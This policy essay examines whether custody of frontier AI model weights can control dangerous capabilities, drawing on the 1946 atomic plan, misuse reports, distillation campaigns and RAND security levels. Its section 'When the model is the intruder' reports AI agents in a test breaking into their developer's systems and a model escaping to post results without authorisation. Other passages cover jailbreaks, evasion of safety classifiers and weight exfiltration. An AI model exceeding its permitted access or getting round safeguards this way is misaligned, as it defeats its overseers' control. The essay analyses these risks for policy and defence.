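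China would have similar complaints about Forethought's project. China could join, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But it would have to buy its share from the 23 per cent set aside for later members. The nine founders would have 67 per cent between them, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so together they could outvote everyone else on any decision.

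One reply is to settle the most sensitive questions in the treaty, before anyone votes. The Atomic Energy Commission took this approach with its idea of a trust, and specified in great detail what the agency could and could not do. The Soviet Union still rejected the basic principle. Another reply is to go ahead without the rival. Belfield recommends this because he thinks including China would create too great a risk of espionage. His partnership could still share its safety assessments and the timing of its training runs, and he argues that a project with many partners would struggle to plan a surprise attack in secret.

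That might reassure China a little, but the rivalry would remain, and removing it was the consultants' main reason for wanting an international owner. Neither proposal puts both powers' models under one owner, because Plan A has no owner and Belfield's partnership excludes one of them. Nobody has yet shown how to get the two powers to give their best models to a body that either might lose control of, and the experience of 1946 suggests that this is the hardest part.

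### Power, delay and the missing monopoly

A single international holder could itself become dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that whoever controlled the only superintelligent systems might be able to take over the world, and a few people could gain control of an international body as they could of a company. Belfield acknowledges that his partnership might reduce the number of leading Western projects from about four to one. Forethought's design tries to prevent abuse of this power with kill switches, divided weights, and a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person. The consultants' precaution was simpler. They wanted to give the Authority no more than security required and leave as much as possible to nations and private firms. An AI project could follow them by holding only the most capable models.

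The safeguards against abuse also slow the project down. Belfield lists several voting systems and finds that each risks deadlock or a vote that the United States would lose, so he leaves the decisions to Washington. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let AI escape human control. It proposes requiring special majorities only for major decisions. That works for choosing a contractor, but the list of major decisions also includes "when to deploy a model". If a dangerous flaw appeared after release, the staff would need the authority to withdraw the model before the vote.

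In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and could offer to give up a monopoly. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from five to 25 years, but it exploded its first device in 1949. Prospectors also found uranium in places where nobody had expected it. Nobody has a comparable monopoly in AI, where open-weight models follow the leading models within months. If Anthropic and OpenAI gave all their weights to an international body, it would soon be only one supplier among many.

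Belfield and Forethought would therefore have the project create a monopoly. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would train models with three or ten times as much computing as anyone would otherwise use, and its members would agree to stop comparable work elsewhere. Belfield would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. He notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list have six to 59 manufacturers each. The chip supply is a better basis for control than the models themselves, but this approach depends on China not building enough good chips of its own. It also requires the companies to give up a very profitable business, so both proposals give them contracts or shares instead of taking over their work.

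### What a company already has

An AI company has engineers who understand its models. An international holder could hire the company, as Forethought suggests, but the consultants would have thought that insufficient. They argued that a body with only police duties would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and that good scientists would not want to work for it. If the company did all the technical work, the holder would have to rely on the company's account of what the model could do.

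Hiring its own engineers would be difficult too. The consultants wanted staff from many nations so that every government could trust the Authority, but protecting against foreign spies tends to require hiring from few. Belfield writes that strict security could involve windowless rooms, questions about money and sex, limits on travel, and rules about citizenship. He expects such conditions to put people off and slow down research. The obvious example of the spying risk is Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who worked on the wartime bomb project and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

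The holder would also need servers. By the time several governments had agreed on a budget, other customers would have bought the current generation of chips, so Belfield suggests ordering the next generation in advance. Governments can, however, speed up the permits and power connections that delay private data centres.

The power to refuse a user may be the hardest thing for an international holder to reproduce. A company can close an account in minutes under its own terms of service. An international holder might have to close the account of a member state's defence ministry or largest bank while that state's government sat on its board. Its staff would need a treaty that let them act before the board met. The United States proposed a similar arrangement in 1946, in which the Authority would make its own administrative decisions and refer only serious threats to the peace to the Security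 Council.

To know whom to refuse, the staff would also have to monitor what people asked the model. Governments that dislike an American company reading their citizens' requests may object almost as much to an international office that employs their rivals' nationals. Licensing a body in each country would avoid this, because each body could monitor its own users. But someone refused by the Dutch licensee could then try the Japanese one, so the licences would need common rules about whom to refuse, and somebody would have to check that every licensee followed them.

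## What users can extract through the interface

A company and an international body would run an API in the same way, keeping the weights on their servers and sending answers to customers. The argument for custody depends on the model's abilities staying on the servers too, but customers can extract them through the answers. A customer may get harmful help during a session, such as code for breaking into a network. A customer may also collect enough answers to train another model, which they can keep using after the provider closes their account.

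### Harmful help during a session

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to spy. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group had got past the model's safeguards and was attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

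Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Some of the passwords in the model's output did not work, and some of its supposed discoveries were public information, so the operators had to check its results.

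GTG-1002 relied mostly on free hacking tools. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts thought the attacks were new in their coordination and volume. The group therefore seems to have got labour from Claude more than secret knowledge. Custody controls labour better than other kinds of help, because the labour stops when the account is closed. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days. The group kept whatever it had already stolen, and Anthropic saw signs that it had given other teams its access to some networks.

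Users can keep software they built with a model's help after they lose access to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

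### Research that could support biological weapons

Anthropic also published five cases of biological research, which it believes no AI company had done before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. It was concerned because their work could contribute to a weapon as well as a medicine, and because they had evaded its controls on who may use Claude.

In two of the cases, the filters worked as Anthropic had designed them to. One began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and escapes the immune system, and they planned to do the work at a military research institute. In the other case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with two of Anthropic's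 weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

The filters let through most of the work in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The applicant proposed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins with possible medical uses. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, while these researchers were experts designing new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's purpose in such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for vetted users.

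In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the testers had switched off the filters, so the test does not establish how often a determined customer would get past them in a closed service.

### Seen, stopped and reported

A defender of custody can reply that the public knows about these cases because Anthropic ran the model. Someone who used an open-weight model on their own computer to redesign a toxin would leave no record with the model's developer. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. No developer could compile such a list for downloaded copies of its model.

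The provider may even learn what outsiders would struggle to find out. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports for a national research programme, so Anthropic learned what the reports left out. The consultants of 1946 hoped for an unmistakable warning when a government seized a plant, but an AI provider may get a warning much earlier, while a project is still a grant application.

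The reply is less convincing on whether a provider can stop people. Anthropic traced the chikungunya request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. It banned all the accounts connected with the request, but the platform's operator was back within days. The operator then used Claude to write much of the code for sending sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partners whose terms leave no record of the content. Cutting off such a customer is a bit like disconnecting a factory that can sign a new contract under another name or buy from another power station.

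Attackers can also use a stolen API key instead of giving a false name. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a key from one of their victims' suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from an honest customer.

A list of detected cases also can't show how many the provider missed. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, and it has a commercial interest in showing that supervision by a provider works. But its account is more believable because it includes unflattering details, such as the operator's return.

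### How distillation copies an ability

Distillation uses a strong model, called the teacher, to train a weaker one, called the student. The student's developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, discards the poor answers and trains the student on the remaining questions and answers. Each training step adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's answer more likely. After enough examples, the student will tend to answer similar new questions the way the teacher would, even though the developer has not copied any of the teacher's weights and the student often has far fewer.

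AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. Anthropic and OpenAI object when rivals secretly train on outputs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in violation of the terms of service.

Many models write out their reasoning, including false starts and corrections, before they answer. A student model can learn more from this reasoning trace than from the teacher's final answer alone. Providers therefore show customers only a summary of the trace or none of it, and much of the recent dispute concerns attempts to get the full trace.

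### The size of the campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

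By September Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
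| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Some of the questions came from the companies' own customers. Anthropic alleges that over ten days Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own Kimi model's, and saved at least some of them for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably connected with the Chinese military, unknowingly sent an American company surveillance footage they were analysing of a single person.

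These accusations come from a competitor, but the American government has made the same general charge. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

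OpenAI disclosed a smaller campaign at the end of September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that on 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests aimed at the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of the group to Moonshot and had stopped the activity by 28 July. It did not say how many attempts succeeded. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* gives a wider count of more than 15,000 users with similar prompts, and says Moonshot may have used the material to train Kimi K3. Moonshot is unlikely to have used most of it for that model, which it announced on 16 July, before the large spikes in requests. Moonshot has denied creating the model by distillation.

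AI companies have also struggled to keep their models' hidden reasoning from users. In August 2026, independent researchers published a way to recover it from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, and the companies blocked it. That month Xint, a security firm, found another flaw in OpenAI's API, which OpenAI fixed on 23 October and Xint disclosed on 26 October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, Xint recovered raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol at every setting it tested. The flaw is evidence that outsiders could obtain this material for about two months, but not that anyone used it, since Xint did not report training a model on what it extracted.

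### How much of a dangerous ability comes across

Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. This is probably because general reasoning is useful for nearly everything. Anthropic published no figures, so readers can't tell how much of the original model's dangerous ability the distilled model gained.

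Other accounts suggest that the copy is incomplete. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*, found that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, but can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has forbidden its AI laboratory to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought the method could keep closing the gap with Claude but would rarely let a company get ahead. It also cites another explanation,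 that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

These are judgements about general ability, and a distilled model could be dangerous even if it never overtakes the original. The closest thing to a test of whether distillation passes on dangerous skills is ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 never completed an attack and the best closed models often did. If Moonshot did distil Claude on the scale Anthropic alleges, it had not acquired that skill by July. But Claude's safeguards may have withheld the relevant answers from Moonshot, in which case the result is evidence that filters work rather than that distillation has a natural limit.

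Z.ai's experience supports that explanation. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai's staff turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Filters and tiered access therefore seem to protect against distillation as well as harmful requests, but the protection is limited by the weakest safeguards on any model of similar ability.

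A student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. The filters stay on the provider's servers, and the student learns to refuse harmful requests only if its developer trains it to. Like theft of the weights, distillation gives someone a model without most of the provider's protections, but the model is weaker and they have to supply the computing to train it.

### Why answers differ from electricity

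A country that bought electricity from the Atomic Development Authority could have run its factories without acquiring any plutonium. The Authority's reactors would have produced heat and plutonium as separate products, so it could have sold the energy and kept the plutonium. A model's answers can't be divided this way. When Claude repairs a customer's program, the repaired program is useful to the customer and is also an example that another model can learn from.

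The buyer would also have used up the electricity, whereas answers can be stored and sold again. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought other users' conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. It could have acquired some of Claude's abilities this way without opening an account.

The consultants could judge a nuclear installation partly by the amount of material in it, because a small amount was not enough for a bomb. Nobody knows of a comparable threshold for a model's answers. A provider can't say that 100,000 answers are safe and a million are not, because the effect depends on which questions the customer asks and how good the student model already is.

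Distillation is also legal, whereas the 1946 plan would have banned separation plants outside the Authority. American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Earlier in the year, Elon Musk had told an American court that AI companies generally use distillation. An outright ban would therefore prohibit much ordinary research, and a narrower rule would have to distinguish an improper campaign from a customer who asks many questions.

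Custody of the weights still has value. A rival that depends on distillation has to keep getting access, avoid detection and find enough advanced chips, and it remains behind the model it copies. But however well a provider guards its weights, the answers it sells to the public can help rivals imitate its model.

### What the defences cost honest users

The simplest defence is a limit on how many requests an account may send. Judging by the companies' own figures, this would probably achieve little against a large network. Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests came through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The requests OpenAI detected averaged about four per user over two days. A limit low enough to stop either campaign would also stop a student revising for an exam. Alibaba's accounts were much busier, each with up to about 850 exchanges a day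 at the peak. A limit might have slowed that campaign, but it could also interrupt a programmer whose coding tool sends a request at every step.

Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. In February, for example, Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also asks some users to prove their identity when it suspects they are reselling access or working from a country where it doesn't offer the service, and bans those who fail. This is hard on people who use resellers for innocent reasons. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026), points out that students and professors in China use such services to try the best tools. Qian thinks fears of systematic distillation through all of these accounts are probably overblown.

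Checks on suspicious users can also affect everyone else. Anthropic put hidden code into Claude Code to track users' locations, and removed it after critics complained that it invaded every user's privacy. Identity checks do little to stop a criminal who uses a customer's stolen key, and closing the account cuts off that customer too.

Hiding the reasoning also makes bad answers harder for customers to diagnose. The full trace may show where the model went wrong, but a summary gives them less information. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to the model's reasoning, because attackers made such changes to get the model to reveal that reasoning. Some developers presumably made them for honest reasons, such as correcting a mistaken instruction, and will have to start the conversation again.

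## Whether the provider can keep the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the weaker imitation a rival company gets by distilling it. Custody therefore depends on the provider keeping control of every copy of the weights, even though it routinely has to make many.

### Where the copies are

During training, a large group of linked chips, called a training cluster, saves the model's weights at intervals so that a breakdown doesn't waste weeks of work. The finished weights then go to the servers that answer requests. Each group of machines that runs the model needs all of the weights, so a popular service runs many copies at once, some on machines owned by cloud companies. Researchers need copies to study and retrain, and the company's own staff often use a model before the public does. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American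 research organisation RAND, lists five settings to protect: training, research, internal use, the public API, and the premises of other organisations that run the model for themselves.

Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the non-profit SL5 Task Force, said in her talk *Security* that weights have also been stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. She expected companies to move these copies into data centres.

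Every extra copy raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one. If each site had a one-in-fifty chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, ten sites would have almost a one-in-five chance of losing at least one, assuming the risks were independent. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the routes to theft, and points out that a thief who finds one can ignore excellent security everywhere else.

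The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few tens at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. To get around this dispute, RAND suggests letting most staff use the weights only through narrow software that makes the file hard to copy. Researchers could still run experiments on the model. This is much the same as Shevlane's structured access, applied to the company's own employees.

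### RAND's five levels

RAND drew on 32 interviews with people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. They include cracking passwords, bribing staff, having a spy apply for a job and sending in an army. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

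| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; records of who gets access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Storing weights only on servers; guards at data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
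| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to protect against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

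Companies don't announce their security levels. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that the most advanced had perhaps adopted some SL4 measures, and that a few were well below the rest. If she was right, a typical developer could keep an opportunistic criminal from stealing its weights but couldn't reliably stop one of its own employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

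In a proposal published by IFP, some of RAND's authors wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the leading models and defend them against the most capable states. They criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for promising no specific measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Their explanation was that a company suffers only part of the harm a theft causes, and risks falling behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security.

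The evidence for 2026 is less direct. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements for SL5, the top level. They want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, so it was evidently still a goal in March 2026. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed ideas, though the draft does not claim their endorsement.

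The draft also shows that the highest level of security, SL5, conflicts with API access. The network it describes has no connection to any outside network, but a model sold through an API has to receive requests from customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its most valuable model in-house for AI research. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether a model could answer requests under SL5. RAND hoped for special hardware with a very narrow interface that would let a company meet the standard while serving the public. Until such hardware exists, a model that the public can use will probably be easier to steal than one used only in-house.

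The network connection that carries a model's answers to customers can also carry its weights, so serving customers can conflict with guarding the weights. The 1946 plan had no such conflict, because a power line can't carry plutonium.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. The time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

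- At 1 gigabit per second, 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.

The first is the speed of a good office connection, so a thief could copy the whole model in an evening. Developers also store some models more compactly. Kimi K3 uses a little over half a byte per weight, so a thief could copy it over the slower connection in about two weeks instead of nearly four.

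These figures are the reason for limiting outgoing traffic. The draft standard keeps the most sensitive weights in an enclave, a small isolated network inside a single building, and restricts how fast data can leave it. The limit is in the hardware, so an intruder who has taken over the software still can't exceed it, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. The enclave can still do useful work because text takes up little data. A 500-word answer is about 3,000 bytes, so a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 400 answers every second. A thief who used the whole connection would crowd out these answers, and somebody would probably notice. If the thief used only a tenth of it to avoid attention, copying the weights would take three months.

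Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output the service has to send. A very popular service may not meet that condition. If it gave a billion answers of 500 words a day, it would send out three terabytes of text daily, three times the size of the model. A thief who could hide the weights in 1 per cent of that traffic would have them all in about five weeks. Dividing the service among many sites would reduce the traffic from each one but require more copies of the weights. This may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

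A limit on the cable also can't stop someone from carrying out a disk. A terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone, and the draft standard requires staff to use encrypted disks for transfers too large for the cable. Companies would therefore have to guard a legitimate route for moving complete models. The draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on them, which would stop a single dishonest employee but not two working together. An intruder could also use the model without copying it. The limit might also make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, which is a considerable drawback for honest work.

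Traffic limits give even less protection to a company's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a technique for improving AI may be spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can pass to a rival through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The rival would still need the chips to train its own model. Weights are worth more to a thief who wants a working model immediately, but they are easier to guard because a company can keep them in a few places.

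Copying the weights also leaves no shortfall in the provider's stock, whereas stealing uranium would have left one. The closest an AI provider can come to weighing its stock is measuring all the data that leaves the building and investigating anything unexplained. The draft recommends such measurements, but they may show only that a large amount of data left. A careful thief would encrypt the weights or disguise them as ordinary traffic, so the provider might never learn what had been copied.

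### What thieves have taken so far

In 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's language model, in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral. Meta had sent its weights to approved researchers, and the Mistral model leaked through a customer with early access, so neither leak was a theft from an API provider's servers. Both companies had given outsiders a copy under set terms, which is closer to the lease in the 1946 plan than to the sale of electricity.

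The more recent cases involve secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, the indictment concerned more than 500 files, including information about the data centres where Google trained its models. Prosecutors alleged that he had a colleague scan his badge so that he appeared to be at work, and that he uploaded the files over about a year by copying their contents into a notes app and converting the notes to PDFs. A traffic limit designed to stop a terabyte would not have blocked these uploads.

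OpenAI has had several failures of this kind. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about its GPT-4 model, though the company said the intruder reached only chat channels open to all staff. In an account published by The Indian Express, five people familiar with the company said employees had warned its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, so anyone with access could see many projects they didn't work on. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including that repository.

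OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. This is plausible, and RAND would recommend such an arrangement. The company also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, which suggests its managers had come to agree with at least some of the complaints.

On 30 September, OpenAI's staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that he was charged with trying to intercept conversations, and that OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He had not been convicted.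 If the accusation is true, he wanted to hear executives' conversations, and no protection for the weights could have stopped him from planting the device.

In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the exposed data included some business contacts and basic account records. According to the newsletter thezvi, Cathedral got in through flaws in other companies' software. The newsletter also says that friendly testers carried out most of the important break-ins of that period, and it predicts that this luck won't last.

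None of these cases is a proven theft of weights. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said after the November elections that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing weights from American companies. He offered no evidence. He wants Congress to make companies fix the problem before they train more powerful models.

The lack of public evidence does little to weaken his claim. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of top state operations they knew about. But the evidence would be missing whether or not a theft had happened, so its absence can't support his claim either. The public cases show that insiders and outsiders have repeatedly gained access to these companies' documents, code and conversations.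 They are poor evidence about the weights, which the companies guard more closely.

### When the model is the intruder

AI models pose a danger that uranium does not, because they can act. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and obtained credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test that day, another model used what the earlier agents had left behind to get administrator access as well.

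OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their tests, which did not require stealing weights. But a thief would also want administrator access, and an agent with another goal might have used it to look for the weights. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing new models, and that employees often modified these tools without checking the changes. OpenAI says it now does such reviews. Wiblin complains that the public has still not heard the full story of the July incident.

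Another OpenAI model had already taken information out of the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased model that was supposed to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. It published only those results, but OpenAI had not authorised it to publish anything. The company paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole tasks, then restored limited access. Transformer also warns that a dishonest employee could use a well-behaved model to hand that model's weights to a foreign government.

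Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developer's, as a kind of insider threat. Their draft contains no measures specific to it, but many defences against spies also apply. For example, a hardware limit on outgoing traffic slows a person or a model copying a terabyte, but it would not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Thiergart said in 2025 that containment could not indefinitely hold a system far more capable than people, and could only provide time to find something better.

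Custody did give OpenAI one advantage in July, when it let the company switch off the research model chiefly responsible, encrypt it and bar researchers from using it, as OpenAI (2026) reported within weeks. AI also helps with security. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that OpenAI used its internal models to identify the person it accuses of planting the device. This carries its own risk, because a company that relies on a model to guard its systems has to trust that model with access to them.

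### After a theft

Police who recovered stolen uranium could weigh it to find out whether any was missing, but if they seized a disk of stolen weights, they could not know whether the thief had made another copy. The provider could therefore never again be confident that it alone had the weights. While the thief keeps the model secret, the provider's rules still restrain everyone else. Once the thief puts it online, guarding particular copies has no value, as RAND accepts.

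If attackers already have access to the model's hacking skills, withdrawing the service would not help, since it would affect only honest customers. The provider might do better to give defenders more access. It had restricted the model to keep those skills from attackers, so once they have them, refusing a hospital's security team achieves very little. Wider access for defenders would not work for biological weapons, because there is no quick fix for the harm they do.

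A single theft does not give the thief the next model. At AISI's estimated rate of progress in hacking, if a model were stolen on the day of its release, the best new model would manage tasks twice as long within five months. This assumes that the provider has found and closed the way in. An intruder who stays undetected can take each new version as it appears, so continuing access of the kind Wiblin suspects would be much worse than a single theft. Even a single theft becomes more serious as models get better at AI research, because the thief could use the stolen model to build the next one. For that reason, Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for companies close to automating that research.

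The thief also needs chips to run the model. In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and judged that a thief could easily afford to misuse stolen weights. Large models now need dozens of specialised chips for each working copy. A criminal group might rent enough for one copy but could not easily get enough for many. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much work a stolen model can do. It would seriously hinder a government that wanted thousands of copies doing research, but would do little to stop a group that wanted a single dangerous procedure.

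Better chips might make stolen weights useless. The draft standard calls for chips that receive encrypted weights and decrypt them only inside the chip, so that someone who controls the surrounding computer, or taps the cables between chips, gets unreadable data. RAND's experts strongly agreed in 2024 that this approach, called confidential computing, was the right next step, although it was not yet ready for commercial use. Two years later Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and manufacturers do not design for an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware, as a government with a data centre on its territory might be able to do.

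## Whether other countries can rely on access that can be withdrawn

A provider that has kept its weights secure can stop serving a customer within minutes. This protects the public when the customer is planning an attack. But a bank or hospital can also lose a model it relies on, through no fault of its own, and if the provider is foreign, a foreign government may make the decision. This happened to Anthropic's customers all over the world in June 2026.

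### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. On Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. People who used the models through cloud companies lost access at the same time because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the company that supplied the model.

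Commerce's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's legal analysis, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), gives the government's side through David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model.

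Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. It said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models for this, no leading company could release a new one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other people could repeat them.

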